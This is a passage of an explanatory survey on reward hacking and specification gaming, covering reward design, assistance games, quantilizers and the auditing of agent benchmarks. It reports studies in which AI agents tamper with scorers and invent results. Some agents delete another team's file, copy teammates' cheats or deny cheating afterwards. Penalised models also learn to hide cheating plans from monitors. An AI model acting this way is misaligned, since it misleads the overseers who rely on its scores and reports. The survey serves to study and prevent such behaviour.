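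The method was tested on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava afterwards. A robot using it entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed throughout training, but lava then registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The robot using the method went to the real target, where both sensors agreed. It also avoided lava when it had no lava detector, only raw measurements of each square. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

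A robot that plans for the worst also avoids a pot of gold if its designer never mentioned gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will make better use of the robot's uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the same assumption about designers. It needs only an initial belief about the true reward that the robot can update, at least approximately, though that belief still has to include something close to the true reward.

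When there are several agents, each agent's context includes the others. If Alice tested one robot on an empty floor, her reward is no evidence of how it should treat a second robot. If the first robot can detect the second, it can be careful around it, but two careful robots may then wait for each other in a doorway. The method would not have helped the three agents in Manheim's model that together crossed a threshold, because none of them could see the total.

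### Teaching a robot what you want

Alice's robot has to work from a reward she has already written. In an *assistance game*, the robot instead learns what a person wants while the two of them act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff, set by the person's true reward, but only the person knows that reward. This gives the person a reason to teach the robot what she wants and the robot a reason to learn it.

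In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. The robot knows that the two values add up to 1, but initially considers every split equally likely.

| What she makes | Worth to her | What the robot concludes | What it makes | Worth to her | Total |
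|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.02 | She prefers paperclips, perhaps strongly | 90 paperclips | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | She likes both about equally | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Without the robot, two paperclips would be the person's better choice. She gives up 0.02 points by choosing differently, but gains 4.1. A robot that assumes people always do what is best for them at that moment can still learn from her, but she teaches it best by choosing something else.

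Early methods could solve only small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that needs exponentially less computation and doesn't assume the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's larger games, too, the person taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. But even these two players can face an equilibrium selection problem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for later work.

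### Two teachers who disagree

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person still wants to maximise their own payoff, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

Suppose Ann wants a robot to spend 20 per cent of its time cleaning and Bob wants 60 per cent. The robot watches each of them work for a day and copies the average. If both are honest, it cleans for 40 per cent of the time. But if Bob cleans all day, the average rises to 60 per cent, which is what he wants. Ann can then bring it down to 50 per cent by not cleaning at all. Neither can now gain by changing their demonstration, and the robot has learned almost nothing about what either of them wants.

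In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) generalise Bob's calculation to a common family of learning methods. With N people, a person's best demonstration is the one closest to N times what they want from the robot, minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations. A computer can find this demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't stop people from gaming the system. In a test on a small grid, one person did best by being honest when the other's tastes were similar, but gained by exaggerating when their tastes were very different.

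The person who made one paperclip and one staple also chose something other than her own best action, but she did it to teach the robot. When there are several people, the robot can't tell whether someone is teaching it or exaggerating. The theorem that nearly every voting rule can be manipulated also applies to demonstrations.

Honest demonstrations also fail to show how strongly each person prefers their favourite option. A robot can serve one person perfectly by knowing only their favourite, but this may not be enough to serve several people. Suppose two people value option X at 0.51 and option Y at 0.49, while a third values X at 0 and Y at 1. If everyone demonstrates their favourite, the robot sees two demonstrations of X and one of Y. It may well choose X, with a total value of 1.02, over Y, with a total of 1.98.

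Learning from work that matters to the people doing it can reduce lying. Suppose three people vote among three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for her second and third choices.

| Her vote | From the robot's choice | From her own demonstration | Total if she demonstrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (three-way tie) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
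| Second choice (wins) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The voter gains by lying if she only has to announce a choice, but does better by being honest if she has to live with her choice for one round before the robot acts for one round. Across all possible preferences of this kind, the share that gives a voter some opportunity to gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth, and longer demonstrations reduce it further. Fickinger and colleagues contrast this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it racist remarks in less than a day, and their tweets did not have to serve any other purpose.

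The remedy works least well when the robot will do most of the work after the lesson, which is also when people most want one. As the robot's share of the work grows, a person's own demonstration matters less by comparison, and the person gains more by misleading the robot. If Ann and Bob each had a robot, both would teach honestly again, but the two robots could then obstruct each other, as the selfish cars do.

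### The case against maximising a proxy

These methods try to learn more about the goal. Designers can also accept that the criterion is a proxy and have agents pursue it less aggressively. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a philosophical argument for this restraint, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, many features make the world better, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some features. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out must be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise an agent could reduce that feature further and use the freed resources to increase one the proxy counts.

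For example, suppose value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best world has about 3.32 of each, for a total value of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, its value rises from 4 to 4.25.

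Neglecting a feature completely is therefore not always worse than doing nothing. Neth adds a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some neglected feature is above its minimum today and no achievable world with that feature at its minimum is as good as today's. Maximising the proxy must then eventually do harm. The condition is plausible for many things people care about. For example, a university department may accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but no number of worthless papers would be an improvement.

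An obvious reply is that we can't avoid proxies. Nobody can write down everything that matters about health or education, and a hospital still has to decide which patients to treat first. Neth accepts this and presents it as half of a dilemma: the true standard is too complicated to use, and any usable standard will eventually fail. But the theorem describes where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins. It is a good reason not to leave an optimiser running on a fixed proxy, but it doesn't show that we should stop using proxies.

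Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop when things get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires noticing the decline, which may come late or have a cause other than the proxy. The cause is harder to find when there are several optimisers, because undoing one agent's change may barely help, as in the threshold example. Neth's model leaves out strategic interaction, but Neth usefully compares neglected features to people excluded from a negotiation. If a system's criterion leaves out a group of people, hard optimisation can take from them whatever the others can use.

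### Choosing at random among good plans

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation without needing to know what is wrong with the proxy. It starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those a competent person might choose. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm,

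expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits a fault in the scoring and gets the highest score. A maximiser always chooses it, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which samples from the top-scoring tenth of plans, chooses it one time in a hundred. This protection depends on such exploits being rare in the base distribution, and it means the agent passes up some of the highest-scoring legitimate plans.

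The guarantee weakens quickly when agents choose separately. Suppose a warehouse jams only if three robots all take an unusual route. If each robot normally takes it 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the jam happens once in a million runs. If the route scores well, three quantilizers with q = 0.1 may each take it 10 per cent of the time, which would cause a jam once in a thousand runs. With n agents, the factor in the guarantee grows from 1/q to (1/q)ⁿ. A central planner could keep the factor at 1/q by applying the method to complete joint plans, but companies that won't share a planner can't do this.

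### Constraints beside the reward

If designers know how agents might exploit a proxy, they can restrict those actions directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a robot to clean a grid with four patches of dirt. A sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty. The robot could raise the sensor's score by carrying dirt to a bin or covering it with a rug. Trained on that score, it reached 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered no dirt to the bin.

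Osei then defined a cost of 1 for every patch the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view is either in the bin or included in the cost, so

rise in the sensor's score = patches delivered + cost.

A strict limit of K on the cost would therefore guarantee that the number of patches the robot delivers is at least the rise in the score minus K. Osei's experiment instead used a penalty of 2 points per unit of cost. The robot again scored 23, but it used no rugs and delivered two patches.

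The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. The second robot also trained for longer, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of its training examples. In an earlier version, where the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, the robot's results fell back towards their old level. Osei tested only one robot on one layout, with a penalty designed for tricks that were already known.

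Constraining each agent also doesn't constrain the system as a whole. If ten robots may each hide one patch, together they may hide ten. In the threshold example, a limit of 3.3 per agent works for three agents but fails once a fourth joins, because the total can then reach 13.2. The designer has to limit the total and assign someone to track it.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack the reward. Singha's method gives less weight to rewards where the agent's value estimates or human raters disagree. It reduced hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in simulated tests with artificial raters. The method assumes that larger errors come with more disagreement, so it misses errors that all the estimates and raters share. The essay judge that shared its writer's history seems to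 have made errors of this kind.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require the designer to know in advance how a policy might exploit the proxy. The method starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary driving, and assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations this policy encounters. Many possible true rewards fit that assumption, so the method looks for the policy that does best if the true reward is the least favourable of them.

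Measure all rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. If a new policy raises the proxy by g, its true reward rises by at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference. With r = 0.6, g = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.6. If the policy gets the same gain with a larger departure, χ² = 2, the guarantee falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the policy may be worse than the reference. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes.

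Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*. ORPO maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. In the table, the reference policy scores 0. The worst case is the lowest average that any reward with the assumed correlation would give, leaving out behaviour the reference policy never shows.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
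|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Training a language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The new method improved the worst case in all five tasks, as intended, but the true reward actually achieved fell in three of them. In the pandemic task, ORPO hacked its proxy, which left out political costs, and did worse than the reference. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's estimate of its departure from the reference more thoroughly, its true reward rose to 1.18, almost matching the new method's. A better estimate could account for most of the new method's improvement over ORPO in this task.

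The method also needs a value for r, which designers can't measure without knowing the true reward. In the tomato task, the reference policy scored 5.96 on the original scale. The method scored 8.24 with r set to 0.4, but only 0.16 with r set to 0.7.

Other agents can change the correlation between the proxy and the goal. In the two-car example, the proxy is car 1's own payoff and the goal is the two cars' average payoff. Across car 1's two choices, the correlation is +1 when car 2 takes the Autobahn on fewer than 80 per cent of days and −1 when it does so more often, so a guarantee based on the old correlation no longer holds once car 2 crosses that threshold.

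### Restraint among other agents

Manheim explains why limiting one's own optimisation is not enough. When several agents accidentally cause a failure together, the agent that fails may be unable to cause it alone, in which case its restraint can't prevent it either. Deliberate exploitation relies on anticipating how the victim will choose, and a restrained choice can be just as predictable. Suppose a shopping program limits its optimisation by picking at random from the top tenth of 100 listings. If a seller adds 50 new listings that all score higher than the rest, the top tenth grows to 15 listings, all from that seller, and the program buys from that seller every time.

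An agent can also cause harm by ignoring others. A *side effect* is a consequence that the reward leaves out, and with several agents it often affects someone else's work. *Be Considerate* (2021), by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, proposes adding others' expected reward to an agent's own. Suppose each car counts the other's payoff with weight w. When both are on the Autobahn, staying is worth 3 + 3w to a car and moving to the beachfront is worth 2 + 6w. The car moves if w is more than one third, which ends the congestion.

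Consideration does not settle which car should move, and if both move, both get 0. It also gives a hostile agent a reason to exaggerate its losses, as Bob exaggerated his love of cleaning. The result also depends on whose losses count. If the two pricing programs gave each other's profits the same weight as their own, both would do best by charging the monopoly price, at their customers' expense.

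## How can a multi-agent system be tested so that its score is hard to game?

Two pricing programs that overcharge customers could still get full marks on a test that measured only how considerate they were to each other. Many tests of multi-agent systems have similar gaps. Sometimes agents score well within the rules but without the skill the tester meant to measure, and sometimes they cheat.

### Battles won blind

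*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) need to observe the battle. Agents trained with only the number of the current time step as input could learn only a fixed sequence of orders. They still won a fair share of battles in many SMAC scenarios, because each scenario starts with the same units in the same places and the game adds little randomness afterwards.

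These agents did defeat the enemy, so they hadn't cheated. But a win counts the same whether the agents used their observations or repeated a fixed sequence of actions. The win rate is therefore an underspecified criterion for a researcher who wants to know whether agents respond to what they see.

The redesigned test, SMACv2, randomizes unit types and starting positions in every battle and tests agents on combinations they have not seen before, so fixed sequences of orders fail. Ellis and colleagues also added a harder version in which an enemy spotted by one agent may stay invisible to its teammates, because without this change agents lost little by seeing only part of the field.

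Other tests can be checked the same way, by removing something that success is supposed to require and seeing whether the score drops. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a customer-service test, τ-bench, that counts empty responses as successes on some tasks. An agent that did nothing scored 38 per cent on its airline tasks. When a customer asks for a change that the airline's rules forbid, the correct result is an unchanged booking, which an agent that does nothing also produces.

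### Right answers from a broken team

Teams of language models can also succeed without the cooperation that a test is meant to measure. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) studied teams that learn from examples which role each agent should play and which agents should exchange messages. They trained a team on one subject and tested it on others. A team trained on legal cases answered 41.8 per cent of university science questions correctly, while a team trained on science answered 38.9 per cent. Yet in one run, the agent assigned to extract legal text instead calculated the efficiency of an engine.

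So and colleagues call this "illusory coordination" and propose two measures to detect it. The first, *role alignment*, is

Rᵢ = S₁ × (1 − S₂),

where S₁ is the similarity between agent i's role description and what it writes, and S₂ is the average similarity between its text and its teammates'. When the legal team moved to science, its role alignment fell to 22 per cent of the original value. The second measure adds up the influence of each incoming message, counted as positive if a judge model finds the message useful and negative if not. For the legal team on science questions, the total was negative, so the messages that shaped the agents' answers were mostly unhelpful ones.

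An experiment that swapped parts of the system is easier to interpret. Replacing the connections between agents with ones learned for other subjects changed accuracy by −5.4 to +2.8 points, while replacing the roles lowered it by 8.6 to 18.6 points. In these teams, what each agent was told to do mattered much more than which agents talked to each other.

The measures themselves may be unreliable. If every agent in a team solves a problem correctly, their texts will resemble one another, which lowers role alignment. With S₁ at 0.6, role alignment drops from 0.3 to 0.06 as S₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent could also raise its score by copying out its role description. Role alignment had almost no correlation with accuracy, which could mean that accuracy hides poor teamwork, as So and colleagues argue, or that role alignment doesn't capture what makes teamwork useful.

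### How often do agents cheat?

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave single agents eight opportunities to score well in a way nobody wanted. In one, an agent has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The agent can report the problem or invent a summary that passes the format check. In another, a customer-service agent should send every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers measured how much more often the agent left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones, so an agent that left it out equally often for both did not count as gaming.

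All the leading models tested gamed their scores some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so the most and two Claude models the least. These models date from 2025, but the study also examined reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is still in use. In four pairs of open models, the version trained this way gamed its score 32 to 170 per cent more often than the version without the training. The average increase was 301 per cent on coding tasks and 43 per cent on the others.

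More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts an agent as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer or reaches its goal in a way that undermines that goal. One agent, told to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

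| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of neighbouring models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance.

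Britain's AI Security Institute found a narrower spread in computer-security tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the model that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. These rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks, rules and models all differ.

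All of these rates are for agents working alone, and they can badly understate how often agents cheat in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested 20,111 agents, based on six models, on tasks with automatic checks where they could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so in 94 per cent of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

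In one experiment, 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. In the first round of another experiment, when agents had no cheat to copy, 33 per cent cheated. The review may therefore have stopped the cheat from spreading without discouraging cheating in general. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

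A tester therefore has to run whole teams, and to run them several times. Agents that read one another's work are not independent observations, and if one agent's early discovery changes what the others do, the next team may behave differently. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes such a discovery. One agent found a gap in a proof checker, and the platform stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques learned how to exploit the gap. The team soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

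### Strangers in the group

Cross-play, which tests agents with partners they did not train with, exposes private conventions in cooperative games. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues, 2021) extends this test to mixed-motive games. A developer trains a population of agents in an environment, filling every place with its own agents. The tester then fills some places with a *background population* of agents that the developer has never seen. The score is the average reward of the developer's agents alone.

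The first version had more than 80 such scenarios, and the second, a year later, had more than 250. To find out what a good score was, Leibo and colleagues also trained agents directly on the test scenarios. If such an agent scores far higher than the agents under test, their low scores are not due to an impossible scenario.

The developer's agents are the majority in some scenarios and visitors in others, and their role can reverse which agent ranks higher. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a visitor among cooperators earns 4 points a round if it always defects and 3 if it always cooperates. Among copies of themselves, defectors earn 1 point a round and cooperators still earn 3. If a test had only visitor scenarios, a developer could game it by submitting the defector.

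In 2023 the organisers turned Melting Pot into a contest. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it drew over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, and that several entries beat the established baseline methods. This is stronger evidence that scores can improve than that agents cooperate, because the score leaves out the background population's rewards. The visiting defector gets its 4 points from partners who get nothing, so a tester who cares about those partners has to add their rewards to the score.

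Testers also have to find or build the unfamiliar partners. Agents that do well with two hundred kinds of partner may fail with a new kind, especially one that tries to make them fail.

### What could the best opponent do?

*Exploitability* measures how much an opponent could gain by learning the best reply to a policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is the value of the game (what perfect play would secure) minus what the policy earns against its worst opponent. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. In a tournament full of players who always throw rock, a policy that always throws paper would win every game. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, its exploitability would still be 1, the maximum, because an opponent who always throws scissors would beat it every time.

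| Agent | Average in this tournament | Against the best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 40% rock, 40% paper, 20% scissors | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equal odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tournament ranks the least safe of the three agents first and the safest last. An agent's exploitability doesn't depend on which other agents entered, so a developer can't improve it by studying them.

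Nobody can compute the best reply to a policy in a large game, so testers freeze the policy and train an attacker to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) did this with KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games by luring KataGo into blunders, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. No ordinary tournament would have exposed the weakness, since nobody would choose to play as the attacker did. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested several defences, and newly trained attackers beat them all.

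A failed attack proves little, because a better attacker might succeed. The measure also doesn't show whether the group does well. Neither of the two selfish cars on the crowded Autobahn can gain by changing roads, so a tester who used only this measure would pass them. The measure is more useful for markets, where Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used it to find the profit that both pricing programs had missed.

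### Copies in the ranking

A tester with many agents and many tasks has to combine the results into one ranking, and the usual average is easy to distort. Suppose agent A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, each averages 0. If somebody enters an exact copy of C, B's average rises to 1/3 and A's falls to −1/3, even though none of the original agents has changed.

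| Agent | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.33 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

B leads because there are now two opponents that it beats. B's developer could have entered the copy on purpose.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) removes this effect with *Nash averaging*. The method uses a game in which two players each choose one of the agents and receive the result of their match. It finds the game's equilibrium, or the most even one if there are several, and scores each agent by its average result against the equilibrium mix of agents. In the example, A and B each get a weight of one third, while C and its copy get one sixth each. All four then score 0, as they should.

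Duplicate tasks can also change a ranking. If agent X scores 90 and 40 on two tasks and agent Y scores 60 on both, X leads by 65 to 60 on average. Adding a copy of the task on which X got 40 puts Y ahead by 60 to 56.7. Balduzzi and colleagues let an imaginary opponent of the agents choose how much weight each task gets, so that duplicates share the weight a single copy would have had. However, the opponent favors the tasks that the agents find hardest. If the collection includes one task that no agent can solve, the opponent puts all the weight on it and every agent scores zero. The weights also come from the results, so they may not match what the user cares about.

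*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. This avoids adding points from one game to winning percentages from another, but it also discards the size of each difference, so a narrow loss counts the same as a heavy one. The paper's preferred voting rule, maximal lotteries, is unaffected by cloned agents but can be affected by cloned tasks. If three tasks rank three agents X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, no agent leads. If the first task is then duplicated, X beats Y by three votes to one and ties with Z, while Z loses to Y. So whoever selects the tasks still has to decide which ones count as different.

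### Attacking the scorer first

Rankings are useless if the scores behind them are wrong. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, gives an example from WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. An agent asked for the duration of a route answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the scorer accepted this although the right answer was 63 minutes. The researcher who posts as moogician lists worse cases. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs for agents to fix, after finding flawed tests in 59.4 per cent of the problems it audited. A coding model had reported a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, but in 24.4 per cent of its runs it had copied the answer from the project's history. The corrected score was 76.2 per cent, a drop of only 5.2 points.

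Testers can look for such holes before anyone competes. The easiest attacks to try are agents that do nothing, answer at random or submit an empty file, all of which should fail. A tester can then tell a capable agent to pass the check without doing the task, fix whatever holes it finds, and repeat the process. After every fix, the tester also has to run a valid solution through the scorer, or the fixes will gradually make the test reject good work. Moogician and colleagues built an agent that looks for these holes in a benchmark's scoring code and ran it on 13 widely used benchmarks.

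If a scorer will judge a large team of agents, an audit of this kind needs a large team to attack it, because a team is more likely than a single agent to find a loophole. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of discovering a particular loophole in a run. Among 100 agents working independently, the chance that at least one discovers it is about 10 per cent. Among 1,200, roughly the number that joined forces in the July 2026 incident, it is about 70 per cent. If the agents share notes, all of them can use a loophole that one of them discovers.

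*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately plants exploits. Since the tester knows where each one is, a program can reliably detect whether an agent used it, without a human or a model having to interpret the run. The method is limited because agents may use exploits that nobody planted, or may notice that an opening looks too convenient and behave better than usual.

### Reading the record

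A process check examines what the agents did to get their score. Poolside, which trains coding models, argues in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that once agents have a command line and web search, nobody can block every shortcut, and the score has to account for the process.

NIST, the US standards agency, warns that spot checks of runs can miss infrequent cheating. If 10 runs in 1,000 contain a cheat and a reviewer reads 50 runs at random, the chance of seeing no cheat is about 60 per cent. Asking the agents whether they cheated is also unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that most of the models would not admit afterwards to having done anything wrong.

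Testers therefore use models to read everything. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, announced in its *leaderboard integrity update* that an agent would judge every passing run. The update distinguishes agents that exploit a loophole, usually by finding solutions on the internet, from people who alter the benchmark or slip their agent information about the tasks. The second kind is cheating by the competitor, which better behaviour by the agent would not prevent.

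These judges need testing as well. Harbor offers 1,000 labelled runs for this purpose, most of them from the group debugml, which has published its own audit of cheating on agent benchmarks. Of these, 469 contain cheating by the competitor's software, 373 contain gaming by the agent, 4 are refusals and 154 are clean. A judge that flagged every run as some kind of cheating would be right 84 per cent of the time, so the collection is better for showing which cheats a judge misses than how often it flags runs that contain no cheating.

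False accusations become the main problem when cheating is rare. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built detectors that found 81.7 per cent of the hacked runs in an expert-labelled sample, and 78.4 per cent of the runs they flagged were real hacks. If a fifth of that sample were hacks, the detectors would have flagged about 5.6 per cent of the honest runs. At the same rates, if only 1 run in 100 were a hack in everyday use, they would flag about 64 runs in every thousand, and only 8 of those would be hacks.

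One of the detectors also compares the reward with the true objective. Researchers can measure both in a simulated game, but a tester who could measure the true objective in practice would have scored the agents on it directly.

A reviewer checking a team of agents has to follow more than one record. If one agent passes a stolen answer to a teammate that uses it in good faith, the teammate's transcript will look clean. The reviewer needs the messages and shared files in the order the agents saw them.

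### Tasks that nobody can solve

Impossible tasks reward cheating. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 35 of which cannot be solved within the rules. An honest agent that solves 80 per cent of the other 65 scores 52. An agent that solves only 40 per cent of those 65 but passes the 35 impossible ones by cheating scores higher, at 26 + 35 = 61.

Some impossible tasks get into a test by accident. In one of the British security tests, the testers misconfigured a task. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off an alarm but caused no harm.

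The first remedy is to keep a task only if somebody has solved it by permitted means. This is slow for hard tasks, and a person's failure to solve one doesn't prove that it is impossible. The second is to let the agent say that it can't finish. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of invented summaries of the empty file fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. This worked less well on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An agent may also decline a task that is merely difficult, so the tester has to score a refusal lower than a solution and higher than a fake.

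Impossible tasks that are removed from the score can be kept in a separate collection to measure how often agents cheat. If a programming test contradicts the instructions, for example, no program that follows the instructions can pass it, so every pass is a detected cheat. Because these tasks are not scored, cheating on them doesn't improve an agent's result.

### One agent with the same budget

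Even an honest score can flatter a team, because five agents use more computing than one. Suppose a single agent solves a problem 40 per cent of the time and a reliable program can check its answers. Five independent attempts will include at least one success with probability

1 − 0.6⁵ = 92 per cent.

If a single agent solves 40 per cent of the problems, a team of five that solves 80 per cent has doubled its score but still done worse than five separate tries by that agent with a checker to pick out a correct answer. Without a checker, the fair comparison may be a majority vote. If an agent gets 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and its errors are independent, the majority of five attempts is right 68 per cent of the time.

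*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared simple methods, including plain repetition, with elaborate agent systems on a set of short programming problems. The simple methods were about as accurate as several of the elaborate systems, some of which cost many times more. Cemri and colleagues similarly observed that teams often gain little over single agents. A multi-agent system should therefore be compared with simpler methods before anyone claims that its agents cooperate well.

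The tester still has to choose what to hold equal when comparing a team with a single agent. If both generate the same number of words, the team may finish sooner because its members work in parallel, but if both run for the same time, the team will usually cost more. If each agent has private information that its principal won't share, a single agent with a bigger budget is not a real alternative to the team.

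### When the test becomes the target

The main objection to these remedies is that Goodhart's law applies to them as much as to the original score, since developers will optimise for any public test that affects their sales or reputation. For example, Terminal-Bench promised to publish its judge so that competitors could check their work before submitting it, but a competitor can also use the judge to find out which cheats it fails to detect.

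One way to make a score harder to game is to keep the test's tasks private, as Gray Swan does, so that they stay out of training data. But outsiders can't check a private test for errors, and many of the flaws in public benchmarks were found because other people could examine them. Outsiders also have to trust the tester. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

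A hidden test also leaks information each time it returns a score. If developers submit 100 equally good versions of an agent, and luck typically moves a score by 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 5 points too high. Limiting the number of submissions and retesting the top-scoring version on fresh tasks both reduce this effect.

A second reply is to keep renewing the test. SMACv2 generates new battles indefinitely, so agents can't succeed by memorising a sequence of orders, but the battles all come from the same generator and agents can adapt to its patterns. Melting Pot's organisers can add background populations. New tests make it harder to compare this year's agents with last year's, unless the tester runs the old agents again or keeps a few secret tasks unchanged. Testers will also have to keep up with the agents. NIST expects that cheating may become a bigger threat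 to evaluations if more capable models are better at finding new ways to do it. However, the newest OpenAI models had low cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, which shows that more capable agents don't necessarily cheat more, at least in ways the test can detect.

Because of that qualification, a third measure is to keep the test results out of training. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen otherwise. When the researchers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to leave out the plans and kept cheating. Using the monitor's output in training made a monitor that had worked well nearly useless.

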